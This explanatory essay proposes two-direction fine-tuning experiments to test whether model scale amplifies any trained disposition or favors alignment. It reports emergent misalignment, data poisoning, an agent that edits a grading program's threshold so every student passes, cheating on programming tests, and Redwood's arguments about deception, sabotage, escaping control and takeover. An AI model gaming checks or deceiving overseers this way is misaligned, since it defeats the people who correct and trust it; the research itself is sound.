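# Experiments to tell whether scale amplifies any trained disposition or favors alignment

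## The two hypotheses about scale and alignment

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict which words come next by training on an enormous body of text. Developers have built ever larger models, and researchers disagree about how size affects their behavior. AI safety researchers call a model "aligned" to the extent that it behaves as its developers and users intend, within ethical limits. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected the published trends and found that some problems worsen as models grow, some improve, and many do neither. For instance, larger models have flattered their users more but judged their own certainty better. One hypothesis is that size strengthens whatever tendencies training gives a model, good or bad. The other is that size itself pushes models toward good behavior, and the bad trends come from something else.

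### From base model to assistant

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text taken from much of the internet and becomes a base model. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026), Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes this stage as learning to simulate every kind of human writer, from mathematicians to anonymous forum posters. A base model has no settled character of its own, so it continues a letter in the tone of its opening, whether kind or cruel.

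In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called "the assistant", which may be named Claude or ChatGPT. They show it good replies to imitate, or score its replies and reinforce the ones that score well. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller dataset. Researchers also fine-tune models for experiments, and a small dataset can change a model's behavior on subjects the data doesn't cover. Evans's group trained a model on 200 examples to answer questions about birds using names that fell out of use after the nineteenth century. The model then behaved like a person of that century on other subjects, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

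The change in that model was to a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Honesty is a disposition, and so is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity (another word for disposition), which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to recognize that a user's theory is wrong and praise it anyway. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) predicted the performance of AI systems better when it measured propensities alongside capabilities.

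The two are hard to distinguish in practice. A model cannot report a bug that it failed to notice, however honest it is. Canale gives the same warning about TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite popular misconceptions. A false answer there may come from a mistaken belief or from a willingness to mislead. A larger model that does better on such a test may simply know more.

### Size, compute and capability

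Here, "scale" means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. The open models in Canale's experiments range from a few million parameters to 72 billion. Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. In Pythia, a family of models made for research, every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so doubling the parameters also doubled the compute. Other developers train their larger models on more text, so size and data rise together. Capability, measured by test scores, is different from scale, since a small recent model can outscore a large old one.

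The hypotheses below concern what happens when a model's size changes and everything else stays the same. Most people who argue about scale and alignment speak instead of "stronger", "smarter" or "more capable" models, and capability may be the right thing to care about. But when a company's new model is both more capable and better behaved than its predecessor, the company has usually changed the data, the post-training and the size together, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

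### The amplifier hypothesis

Suppose researchers take models that differ only in size and fine-tune one copy of each toward honesty and another toward dishonesty, using datasets that mirror each other. Under the amplifier hypothesis, both copies move further from their starting point as model size increases, and they move equally far in opposite directions. Scale would strengthen whichever disposition was trained, without favoring either one. Larger models would therefore look better than smaller ones where developers train well and worse where they train badly.

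The best argument for this view is that larger models are better at understanding what a narrow set of examples has in common, which a model must do to learn a broad disposition from them. Evans offers this kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task. His group trained models to write insecure code without disclosing the security holes to the user. GPT-4o, one of the stronger models of its day, became deceptive and malicious on unrelated subjects, while weaker models showed much less of this behavior. Weaker models may not fully see why writing such code is bad. Evans points out that this requires noticing the security hole and recognizing that the user never asked for it and may be harmed by it.

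This explanation should apply to good behavior too, since a model that better understands why some code is malicious should also better understand why a reply is conscientious. When asked whether a narrow good behavior learned in training might spread in the same way, Evans expected the two effects to be "quite symmetric". Together, his remarks come close to the amplifier hypothesis, although the expectation of symmetry is a guess about experiments that researchers have hardly begun.

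In her notes on the interview with Evans, the host, Qureshi (2026), writes without qualification that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones. Evans limits the finding to the insecure-code dataset, adding that other datasets do produce the effect in weaker models and that the general relation with model strength is not "that well understood". Even if stronger models do prove more vulnerable, that result alone would fit both the amplifier hypothesis and the view that scale favors misalignment. Telling them apart would require the matching experiment with good training.

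The closest published statement of the amplifier hypothesis comes from Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. They put AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) through 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario came in two wordings, which gave 80 runs per model. In two families they compared a smaller model with a larger one:

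| Family | Smaller model's misconduct rate | Larger model's misconduct rate | Runs where only the larger misbehaved | Runs where only the smaller misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters and the much larger Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 | 13 |

Records of individual runs suggest how greater ability can help a model either pursue a metric or recognize ethical limits. In one scenario, the agent had to grade students and was told that at least 85% must pass. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the passing grade, and tried other thresholds until every student passed. In a hospital scenario with a cost target, the smaller Qwen model stayed within budget by leaving out a scan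 for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever. The larger model identified the symptoms as a possible surgical emergency and ordered the scan, even though this meant missing the target. Li and colleagues conclude that scale has no "fixed safety direction" and that it amplifies either the pursuit of the metric or the recognition of ethical limits, whichever weighs more in the model's plan.

This interpretation is based on two pairs of models and was made after the results were known. Li and colleagues assume that training was constant within each family, and they did not measure beforehand whether ethics or the metric weighed more in each. Without that measurement, the interpretation could fit almost any outcome, since any improvement can be explained by ethics weighing more and any decline by the metric weighing more. A simpler rule, that scale amplifies the tendency already visible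 in the small model, fits the same results poorly. The small Qwen model misbehaved more often than the small gpt-oss model, yet only the Qwen family improved with scale.

### The alignment-favoring hypothesis

The hypothesis that scale favors alignment includes two separate claims. The first is that when no training targets a disposition in either direction, larger models will show the desired form of it more than smaller ones do. The second is that as models grow, desired dispositions become easier to instill relative to their opposites, either because they need fewer examples or because the same examples have a larger effect. The comparison with opposites is necessary because larger models may well learn everything faster, which the amplifier hypothesis also allows.

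Either claim could be true without the other. Larger models might start out more honest than small ones and still be just as easy to train to lie as to be honest. Or they might start out no more honest than small ones, but be easier to train to be honest than to lie.

Harry Law argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) that models learn human norms by learning to predict human writing. That writing is full of promises, accusations, excuses and justifications, and a model cannot predict it well without learning the norms that govern it. In his view, post-training then selects among patterns of conduct already learned in pretraining. If that is right, alignment should "deepen as models scale", because larger models learn richer representations of human norms, and some of the improvement should come without extra work in post-training.

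The weak point in the argument that scale favors alignment is the step from knowing norms to following them. Law himself raises the objection that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not thereby a saint. He answers that a model that has absorbed the whole of human moral life gives post-training something to work with. That is true, but bad training can draw on the same knowledge, and a larger model should represent malicious characters better too. Law concedes that models inherit "all of us" and not only the best, and Evans likewise suspects that the malicious characters in his experiments are remixed from characters in the pretraining data.

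So the argument also needs the premise that human text favors good conduct and that larger models learn this tendency more fully. That may be true, since most advice people write is meant to help, and most cruelty in writing comes with some sign of disapproval. But Evans notes that the AIs in existing text are often science-fiction characters who turn bad, and that there are few examples of the very capable and very helpful assistant that companies want.

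Law names two findings that would count against his view. The first is that base models tend no more toward human behavior under one framing of a prompt than another. The second is that post-training aligns a system just as readily when its training contained nothing human. Both findings bear on whether pretraining contributes to alignment at all. If it contributed equally at every model size, Law's view would pass both tests, but the claim about scale would still lack support.

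Garriga-Alonso (2025) is the clearest advocate of the claim about teaching. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* proposes that models learn good and bad from pretraining, and that training on human values then quickly pushes them into a "good attractor", a state that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Garriga-Alonso, who is fairly but not fully convinced, observes that developers keep applying more reinforcement learning to smarter models and that the models only get better at following intent. The essay also notes that it is hard to make a model dishonest or evil by prompting alone, and that doing so requires fine-tuning.

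That difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models have already been through long post-training in the desired direction, which may be why they resist bad prompts. The essay also quotes a test that gave an AI trader an incentive to engage in insider dealing. System prompts (standing instructions to the model) that strongly discouraged misconduct brought the rate of misconduct to nearly 0%, and prompts that strongly encouraged it brought the rate to nearly 100%. Garriga-Alonso takes this as a sign that models try to do what people want, but we would equally expect this result from a system that follows whichever direction it receives.

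Garriga-Alonso cites work by the research group FAR AI on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks designed to trick it. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn resistance, but attackers gained from scale too, so Garriga-Alonso calls the overall evidence from that work "basically a wash". Moreover, faster learning of a good disposition supports the alignment-favoring hypothesis only if scale speeds up the learning of a bad one less.

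*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a variant of the trend that reverses at a critical model size. Better reasoning accompanies lower truthfulness below that size and higher truthfulness above it. Across eight Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between a reasoning test and TruthfulQA was −0.989. Among models above 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, it was above +0.78. However, the positive correlation comes from comparing families trained on different data, and Pythia's size range overlaps with theirs, so the reversal may be partly due to differences between the families.

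### Scale favoring misalignment, or favoring nothing

Scale could also favor misalignment, so that larger models have worse defaults or learn undesired dispositions relatively more easily. Much of the argument for this is about how dangerous larger models are, not what dispositions they have. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an analysis from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, clearly distinguishes the two.

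On dispositions, Redwood argues that AIs with stronger opaque reasoning, which leaves no text for overseers to read, are more likely to end up deceiving their developers and working against them without anyone detecting it or training it out. It adds that future capability will increasingly come from sources that make this more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks. Redwood also argues that companies will give more capable AIs more autonomy and check their work less, and that such AIs will be better at sabotage, at escaping control and at holding power once they have it. This added opportunity and power would raise the risk even if all models, large or small, had the same dispositions.

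Redwood's estimates combine all of these routes. If a company took no special precautions, an AI that could triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance rises to about 5% for an AI that could speed up the research tenfold, and to about 25% for one that could fully automate it. The risk could rise this steeply even if AIs' dispositions improved as they became more capable.

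In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned so far, and also much more capable and more autonomously used than any before it. In the model's system card, Anthropic added that it also carried the greatest alignment-related risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic compared the model to a careful, seasoned mountain guide who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. The danger comes from the guide's skill, not from any decline in her character. Tests of the two hypotheses therefore need to measure a model's character rather than the risk it poses.

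Another argument, more directly about dispositions, concerns reinforcement learning. The alignment researcher Jan Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it was far from obvious beforehand whether models would stay aligned as this training was greatly expanded. Models that learn to act over many steps might pick up unwanted goals that help them succeed, and deceive people in the process. Early models of this type did show worrying signs, including a tendency to cheat on programming tests, but Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. Here, too, the suspected cause is the type and amount of training, and a small model trained the same way might develop the same problems.

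Scale may also have no systematic effect on dispositions. The best argument for this null hypothesis is that models of similar ability can differ widely. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests whether agents use relevant hints in their working environment while ignoring unrelated instructions planted there. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same on ordinary command-line tasks, 73% and 70%, but 23% and 72% on this test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment shrank from about −0.45 to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40, though the new estimate's margin of error still included the earlier value.

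These figures make it plausible that developers' choices matter more than scale. They do not establish the null, because they compare capability across companies that train differently, and those differences could easily hide a steady effect of size. The null may also be true of one disposition and false of another. Canale proposes treating alignment as several relations with scale and measuring each separately, and the same caution applies to all the hypotheses here. For example, scale might amplify either sycophancy or its opposite, depending on which was trained, but favor honesty over dishonesty.

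### Why the orthogonality thesis does not settle the matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which often comes up in this debate, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goals can be. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the rival hypotheses are about which combinations a particular way of building models tends to produce. A finding that larger language models are reliably kinder would not refute the thesis, since someone could still build a large and unkind one. Refuting it would require showing that some combinations cannot exist. The thesis also doesn't support the amplifier hypothesis, though the two may sound similar, because combinations can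 all be possible without being equally likely or equally easy to train.

Law accepts the orthogonality thesis in the abstract and fairly objects to using it as a forecast for systems trained on human text. Law also writes that orthogonality "should predict" that a model could learn the literal meaning of language without its social norms, but the thesis implies nothing about what a model will learn from a given body of text. That depends on the text, the training and perhaps the size of the model, and only experiments on trained models can show how much each contributes.

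## Why a test must train in both directions

Researchers have to train copies of each model in both directions, at several model sizes, to tell the hypotheses apart. The experiment has two training conditions, or arms. The good arm trains a copy toward the desired disposition, and the bad arm trains a copy toward its opposite. The test is sign-symmetric if the arms differ only in direction. A study with only one arm needs fewer training runs, but its results will fit more than one hypothesis.

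### The midpoint and the gap

Suppose both arms take the same test, on which a higher score means more desired behavior. A model with N parameters, trained in direction s, scores

y = m(N) + s·g(N)

where s is +1 in the good arm and −1 in the bad arm. The midpoint, m, is the average of the two arms' scores. The gap, g, is half the difference between them. If the good arm scores 80 and the bad arm 20, the midpoint is 50 and the gap is 30.

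The equation holds by definition, since any two scores have a midpoint and a gap. The hypotheses make different predictions about how these two quantities change as N grows. The amplifier hypothesis predicts that the gap widens while the midpoint stays flat. The alignment-favoring hypothesis predicts that the midpoint rises. If scale favors misalignment, the midpoint falls, and if scale has no effect, neither quantity changes.

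Amplification and a tilt toward alignment can also occur together. If the arms scored 60 and 40 in a small model and 90 and 30 in a large one, the gap between them would grow from 20 to 60, showing amplification, and their midpoint would rise from 50 to 60, showing a tilt toward alignment.

### Different worlds, same single arm

The invented scores below are for models of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, in that order.

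| What scale does | Good arm | Bad arm | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies any disposition | 60, 70, 80 | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 50, 50 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Favors alignment | 60, 70, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | 50, 60, 70 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Favors misalignment | 60, 50, 40 | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 40, 30 | 10, 10, 10 |

A team that trains only for honesty sees scores of 60, 70 and 80 whether scale amplifies everything or favors alignment. It may well conclude that alignment gets easier with scale, even if larger models have also become easier to corrupt. Training only for dishonesty gives 40, 30 and 20 whether scale amplifies everything or favors misalignment, and may lead a team to the reverse conclusion. Testing more models or asking more questions would not help either team, because each needs results from the training direction it left out.

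In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran what amounts to the harmful half of such a test. They fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data containing up to 2% harmful examples. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behavior, although the Gemma 2 family appeared to show the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, which would fit the hypothesis that scale amplifies any trained disposition. Or fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models, which would mean that scale favors misalignment in this respect. They suggest that future researchers compare the scaling trends for harmful and benign behavior, which would add the benign half of the test.

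### A better start or easier learning

A rising midpoint supports the alignment-favoring hypothesis but doesn't show whether larger models start out better or learn good dispositions more easily. To tell these apart, researchers also need the default, y0, the same model's score before training in either direction.

Good training raises the score by m + g − y0, and bad training lowers it by y0 − m + g. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the asymmetry:

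2(m − y0)

In the world where scale favors alignment, the 100-billion-parameter model's arms score 80 and 60, so its midpoint is 70. If its default is also 70, each training moved it by 10 points and the asymmetry is zero. The larger model just started with a higher score. If its default is 62, good training added 18 points and bad training removed only 2, so the asymmetry is 16 and the good disposition was easier to instill.

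Bowen and colleagues scored each model by its change from its own default. This removes differences in starting point, but in a study that trains models only toward bad behavior, the change still equals the gap plus y0 − m. The change alone is not enough to determine those two terms separately.

If the default were 55, even the bad training would have raised the score by 5 points. This can happen because fine-tuning has side effects largely unrelated to what the examples teach. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, using either correct or subtly harmful answers to the same questions. Even training on the correct answers made the models refuse harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its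 step-by-step reasoning switched off.

A side effect like this moves both arms in the same direction, which also moves the midpoint. If the effect grew or shrank with model size, the midpoint would drift with scale for a reason unrelated to either hypothesis. Kaplan therefore compared the copy trained on harmful advice with the copy trained on correct advice, not with the untouched model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise studies emergent misalignment by pairing nearly every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format. Training on the controls hardly changed the models' behavior overall, which links the misalignment to the content of the harmful answers. In one case, however, part of the shift may have come from training on code of any kind.

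A two-direction test can do the same with a third arm, in which the model is trained on the same questions with neutral answers. That arm's score should replace y0 in the asymmetry formula. The model's score before any of this training is still the right figure for testing the claim that larger models start out better.

### Equal pushes near a ceiling

Post-trained models often score close to the 100% ceiling. A model that is honest 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points but can fall by 90. Training that pushes equally hard in both directions will therefore seem to have a larger effect when it pushes against honesty.

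Statisticians often handle this by converting percentages to log-odds. The odds of an honest answer are the probability of an honest answer divided by the probability of a dishonest one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% has about 4.6. Log-odds have no ceiling, so a push of a given size is always possible. The next table shows how a push of 2 log-odds units in each direction changes three defaults.

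| Default | Good arm | Bad arm | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 20.7 | 46.1 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 54.9% | 8.5 | 35.1 |

From a default of 90%, the good arm reaches about 98.5% and the bad arm falls to about 55%. Bad training appears four times as powerful as good training, though the pushes were equal. Suppose the rows are three models of increasing size, and the only difference is that larger models start out better. In percentages, the asymmetry goes from zero to about −27 points, as if scale had made models easier to corrupt than to improve. The gap also shrinks from 38 points to 22, which could hide real amplification. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a statistics paper, uses "compression" for apparent interactions that come only from the shape of the log-odds curve.

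In Kaplan's results, for example, Qwen tested with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to 95.6% of questions about whether it would seek extra resources or power before this training, 96.6% after training on correct advice, and 84.5% after training on harmful advice. The loss was eleven times the gain in percentage points, but only about five times in log-odds (1.38 against 0.27). Most of the remaining imbalance probably arises because correct medical advice is close to what the model would have said anyway, so training on it hardly changes the model. Training on correct advice is therefore a good control, but it is not the opposite of training on harmful advice.

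With Qwen's reasoning switched off, the model's scores started lower, and the difference between the correct-advice and harmful-advice copies grew from 12 points to 43. In log-odds the increase was much smaller, from about 1.7 to 2.2, so much of the apparent change came from the ceiling. When only three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the difference was about 1 point with reasoning and 30 without, or 0.3 and 1.7 in log-odds. That increase is still large in log-odds, and Kaplan likewise concludes that the ceiling explains only part of reasoning's effect.

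The best evidence that training acts on the log-odds scale comes from other ways of changing a model's behavior. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 example answers in the voice of, for instance, a narcissist. They also steered the models by adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it ran. Both methods shifted the log-odds of persona-like answers, and the two shifts added together. A formula based on this result predicted probabilities it had not been fitted to with a correlation of 0.98. However, the study covered only yes-or-no answers in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and very strong steering broke the pattern. None of the experiments involved fine-tuning, so log-odds are only a sensible default for it.

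The choice of measurement scale matters because it can create or remove an interaction, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, cite a lung cancer study in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. The combined figure is far below the 221 expected if the risks multiply, which is a strong interaction on a multiplicative scale. But it is not significantly different from the 31 expected if the extra risks add, so the same data show no significant interaction on an additive scale. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. A reversal, in which a treatment helps one group and harms another, is never removable.

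In the two-arm test, some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If both arms score higher in larger models, the midpoint rises on every such scale, and if the good arm rises with size while the bad arm falls, the gap widens. Whether the midpoint stayed flat in the second case depends on the scale. The asymmetry also depends on the scale in nearly every case, because it compares the sizes of two changes in score. The claim that good dispositions are easier to learn is therefore harder to establish than the claim that larger models start out better.

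Log-odds also don't correct errors in scoring. Suppose the judge mislabels 2% of all replies. From a 90% default, two equal pushes of 2 units would then measure as 1.3 upward and 1.8 downward, because the judge's mistakes outnumber the few dishonest replies that remain in the good arm. Finer grading may not help. When Kaplan had a second judge grade replies from 1 to 7, 97% of the replies from the correct-advice copy got a 7. Harder questions are a better remedy, because they bring the default nearer to 50%.

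Log-odds are the wrong scale for judging consequences, because users are affected by how many dishonest answers they get. In the 90% example, good training prevents about 8 dishonest answers in every hundred, while bad training causes 35 more. A study should use log-odds to test the hypotheses and also report percentages to describe the harm.

### What makes two dispositions opposites

Two datasets with opposite names can differ in more than the direction they train. The examples in both arms should be equally long, equally difficult to produce, and equally easy for a model to predict once it has seen the pattern. The two target behaviors should also be equally far from the model's default behavior.

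The last condition is the hardest to meet with a finished assistant, because its developers have already trained it in one direction. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probability that three versions of a Qwen model assigned to a harmful answer. The probability was very low for the ordinary assistant, but similarly high for the base model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code. The comparison used only one question and answer, but it suggests that bad training may partly undo earlier training instead of teaching something new. The good arm would then have to teach the model new behavior, while the bad arm would be returning it to old behavior.

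Earlier training can also make a model resist. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to make a post-trained model act out both ends of 54 trait scales that each had one harmful end. When the prompt simply told the model to show the trait, it failed to act out the harmful end on 18 of the scales. It failed on none when it played a named fictional character and the prompt also named the trait, so it had been able to act out the harmful end of those 18 scales all along.

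Starting both arms from a base model avoids this problem. The base model still has the leanings it absorbed from human writing, but the test should keep those, since Harry Law's argument for alignment by default depends on them. Even if both targets are equally far from the starting point, one may be easier to reach. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured how far hints in the prompt could push models each way on moral choices, including ones where they had no initial preference. In 44% of the medical triage cases with no initial preference, one option was significantly easier to push toward, even when measured in log-odds. When models did have a preference, they were generally easier to push further toward it. So if good training works better, the model's default leaning might be the reason. One way to check is to include dispositions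 whose default is bad, such as sycophancy in a model that already flatters its users.

### Honesty and lying

Honesty and lying are poorly matched for this test unless researchers take considerable care, even though they seem like the natural pair. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. A model that merely reproduced its training data would give the correct solution half the probability.

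When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When every error followed one consistent false rule, models of every size from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters gave it slightly less than half. Much of that shortfall arose because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In these experiments, then, truth mostly had an advantage over errors that were hard to predict, and little or none over consistent ones.

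This could easily mislead someone studying scale. When the errors were random, the correct share rose from 18.6% in the smallest model to 59.0% in the largest, which looks like scale favoring truth. The share hardly changed when the errors followed a consistent rule. Part of the rise was an artifact, because the smallest models assigned probability to answers that never appeared in training. In a separate set of models from 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the share stayed near 55% with random errors and near 50% with consistent ones.

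Krestnikov also shows how scoring can overstate a model's honesty. Suppose a model tells the truth half the time and divides the other half equally among ten lies. Each lie then has a probability of only 5%, so the truth wins every one-to-one comparison even though the model lies half the time. Researchers should add up the probabilities of all the lies and compare the total with the probability of the truth. In the 86-million-parameter model, counting only the one false answer that appeared in training raised the share for truth from 59.0% to 77.6%.

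Lying also takes more computation than telling the truth. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. They found traces of candidate lies, including Sydney and Melbourne, in the model's processing of the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Disabling parts of this computation often made the model tell the truth, and truthful answers did not depend on it in the same way. Lying ability also rose with model size. If a bad arm gets worse with scale, larger models may therefore be better at lying but no more disposed to lie.

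Two changes would make the comparison between training to lie and training to tell the truth fairer. The lies can follow a rule as consistent as telling the truth, such as always giving the most common misconception. Models can also choose between two ready-written answers of equal length, on questions that even the smallest model gets right without being trained to lie. Some difference in difficulty would remain, since a model has to recognize the right answer to avoid it reliably.

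### Caution and recklessness

Caution and recklessness are easier to match, because both arms can face the same choice between a sure payment and a gamble, and their answers can differ by a single letter. But more caution is not always better.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious, because a cautious AI with bad goals might prefer a modest deal with humans to a risky rebellion. They wanted a specific degree of caution. The ideal agent takes a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. Half of their worked examples end in the safe choice and half in the gamble, and they tested separately for excessive caution. One trained model, Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree.

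The ideal degree of caution lies between recklessness and timidity, so counting safe choices does not measure it. A test could train some models toward that ideal, others to be reckless, and others to be timid. But choosing the right degree of caution takes more calculation than always playing safe or always gambling, so larger models might do better through skill alone. Dhoot and colleagues trained two model sizes in each of two families, but did not train any models to be reckless.

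In the simpler version, one arm always takes the sure payment and the other always gambles. The arms are well matched on every criterion except distance from the default. This version is a good test of whether scale amplifies a trained disposition, but it provides little evidence about whether scale favors alignment, because neither extreme is the desired disposition.

### A pair with no moral side

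Researchers also need to know how unequal two opposing dispositions tend to be when both are morally neutral. Preferences for colors or animals can provide this baseline, and the available results suggest that inequality is common.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The teacher model was instructed to favor two colors at once. When its internal representations of the two colors pointed in opposing directions, the student learned one preference much more strongly than the other, with an average difference of 5.38 nats (natural-logarithm units of probability), compared with 3.05 for pairs with similar representations. The colors may have competed because each student received both together, which would not happen if each color were trained in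 a separate arm of the experiment.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) comes closer to a two-direction test. It compares models trained on preference data with models trained on the same data with the labels swapped, scoring each by its win rate against a control model. In one setting, training for lions gave a win rate of 96% and swapped training gave 4%, equally far from 50%. The same method gave asymmetric results for cats (80% and 2%) and pandas (44% and 28%).

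An asymmetry between honesty and lying therefore means little unless it is larger than the asymmetries of many neutral pairs trained in the same way. To support a claim about scale, it should also change with model size in a way that the neutral pairs' asymmetries do not. The number of neutral pairs needed depends on how much their asymmetries vary.

### When good and bad are not mirror images

A critic might object that this matching is futile because good and bad differ in kind. Harm can consist of a few recognizable acts, such as theft or betrayal, while benefit takes many forms and depends on the situation. A model could then learn harm as a simple pattern but would have to learn goodness case by case.

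Starace and Soule provide some evidence for this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*. They prompted a model to play characters who each had one of nine moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and trained a second program to infer the outlook from the character's actions. The program identified evil characters 43.0% of the time and good ones 30.5% of the time, while random guessing would be right 11% of the time. They explain that helping can come from kindness, rule-following or calculation, whereas exploiting others points more clearly to an evil character.

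The evidence is limited, though, and "bad is simpler" is not a general rule. The model was playing characters, and no one had trained it to be good or evil. Starace and Soule accept a possible confound, that safety training may have made the model's evil characters stilted and easy to spot. Characters of one evil type, neutral evil, were harder to identify than the average good one, at 28.0%. Honesty also seems simpler than dishonesty, since a question usually has one true answer and many false ones.

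Still, the objection is partly right, and it affects what researchers should measure. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) steered models along four pairs of opposing traits, including evil and nurturing. It derived each trait's direction separately so that the method would not force paired traits to have opposite directions. The antisocial traits raised hostility, and the prosocial traits raised emotional attunement. A test that scored only hostility might therefore record a large effect in the bad arm and a small one in the good arm. Scoring both arms on both hostility and emotional attunement guards against this.

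The most direct answer to the critic is to define both dispositions by the same concrete choice. For example, an agent that finds a bug in its own work can report it or hide it. Each option is one specific act, which makes the arms comparable. But if scale favors alignment because good conduct is richer, or more common in human writing, matching the arms too closely removes the effect the experiment was meant to find. Researchers can run the test both ways, once with tightly matched choices and once with natural examples of good and bad conduct. If good training had an advantage only with natural examples, that advantage would come from how good and bad conduct differ in practice, and it would still matter to developers, who train on natural examples.

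Good and bad dispositions do not have to be exact opposites for the test to answer the question about scale. If kindness were harder to teach than cruelty by the same amount in every model, the midpoint would be lower at every size, but its trend would be unchanged. On a suitable measurement scale, fixed differences between the arms cancel when researchers compare small models with large ones. Only differences that change with model size, such as skill at lying, can mislead them.

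## What trends across released and base models show

The cheapest way to study scale is to give existing models the same test of some disposition and look for a trend with size. Such a study can cover dozens of models, far more than most researchers could afford to train in both directions. But the researchers didn't control how developers built the models, and large models usually differ from small ones in more than size.

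### What each hypothesis predicts without deliberate training

The hypotheses disagree most clearly about dispositions that no training stage deliberately encouraged or discouraged. If scale amplifies only trained dispositions, it has nothing to strengthen here, so larger models should look better on some of these dispositions, worse on others and unchanged on many. If scale favors alignment, larger models should look better on most of them.

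Pretraining complicates this, because it is training too. Human writing may lean toward one side of a disposition without anyone having intended it, and an amplifier would magnify that leaning. Suppose the score for disposition k changes by

a + b·L<sub>k</sub>

points with each tenfold increase in size. L<sub>k</sub> is how far the pretraining text leans toward the desired side of that disposition, and it is negative if the text leans away. The number b is how strongly scale magnifies the leaning. The number a is a push toward the desired side that scale gives every disposition, whatever the text contains. In its pure form, the amplifier hypothesis says that b is positive and a is zero. If scale itself favors alignment, a is positive.

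When L is 1 for everything a study measures, the study can estimate only the sum of a and b, so a rise of 4 points could be all amplification or all tilt. Researchers can separate the two by also measuring a disposition on which the text leans away from alignment. If L is −1, amplification alone would produce a fall of 4 points, while a general tilt alone would still produce a rise of 4. Nobody has a good way to measure L directly, but researchers can change it by training models of the same sizes on different bodies of text.

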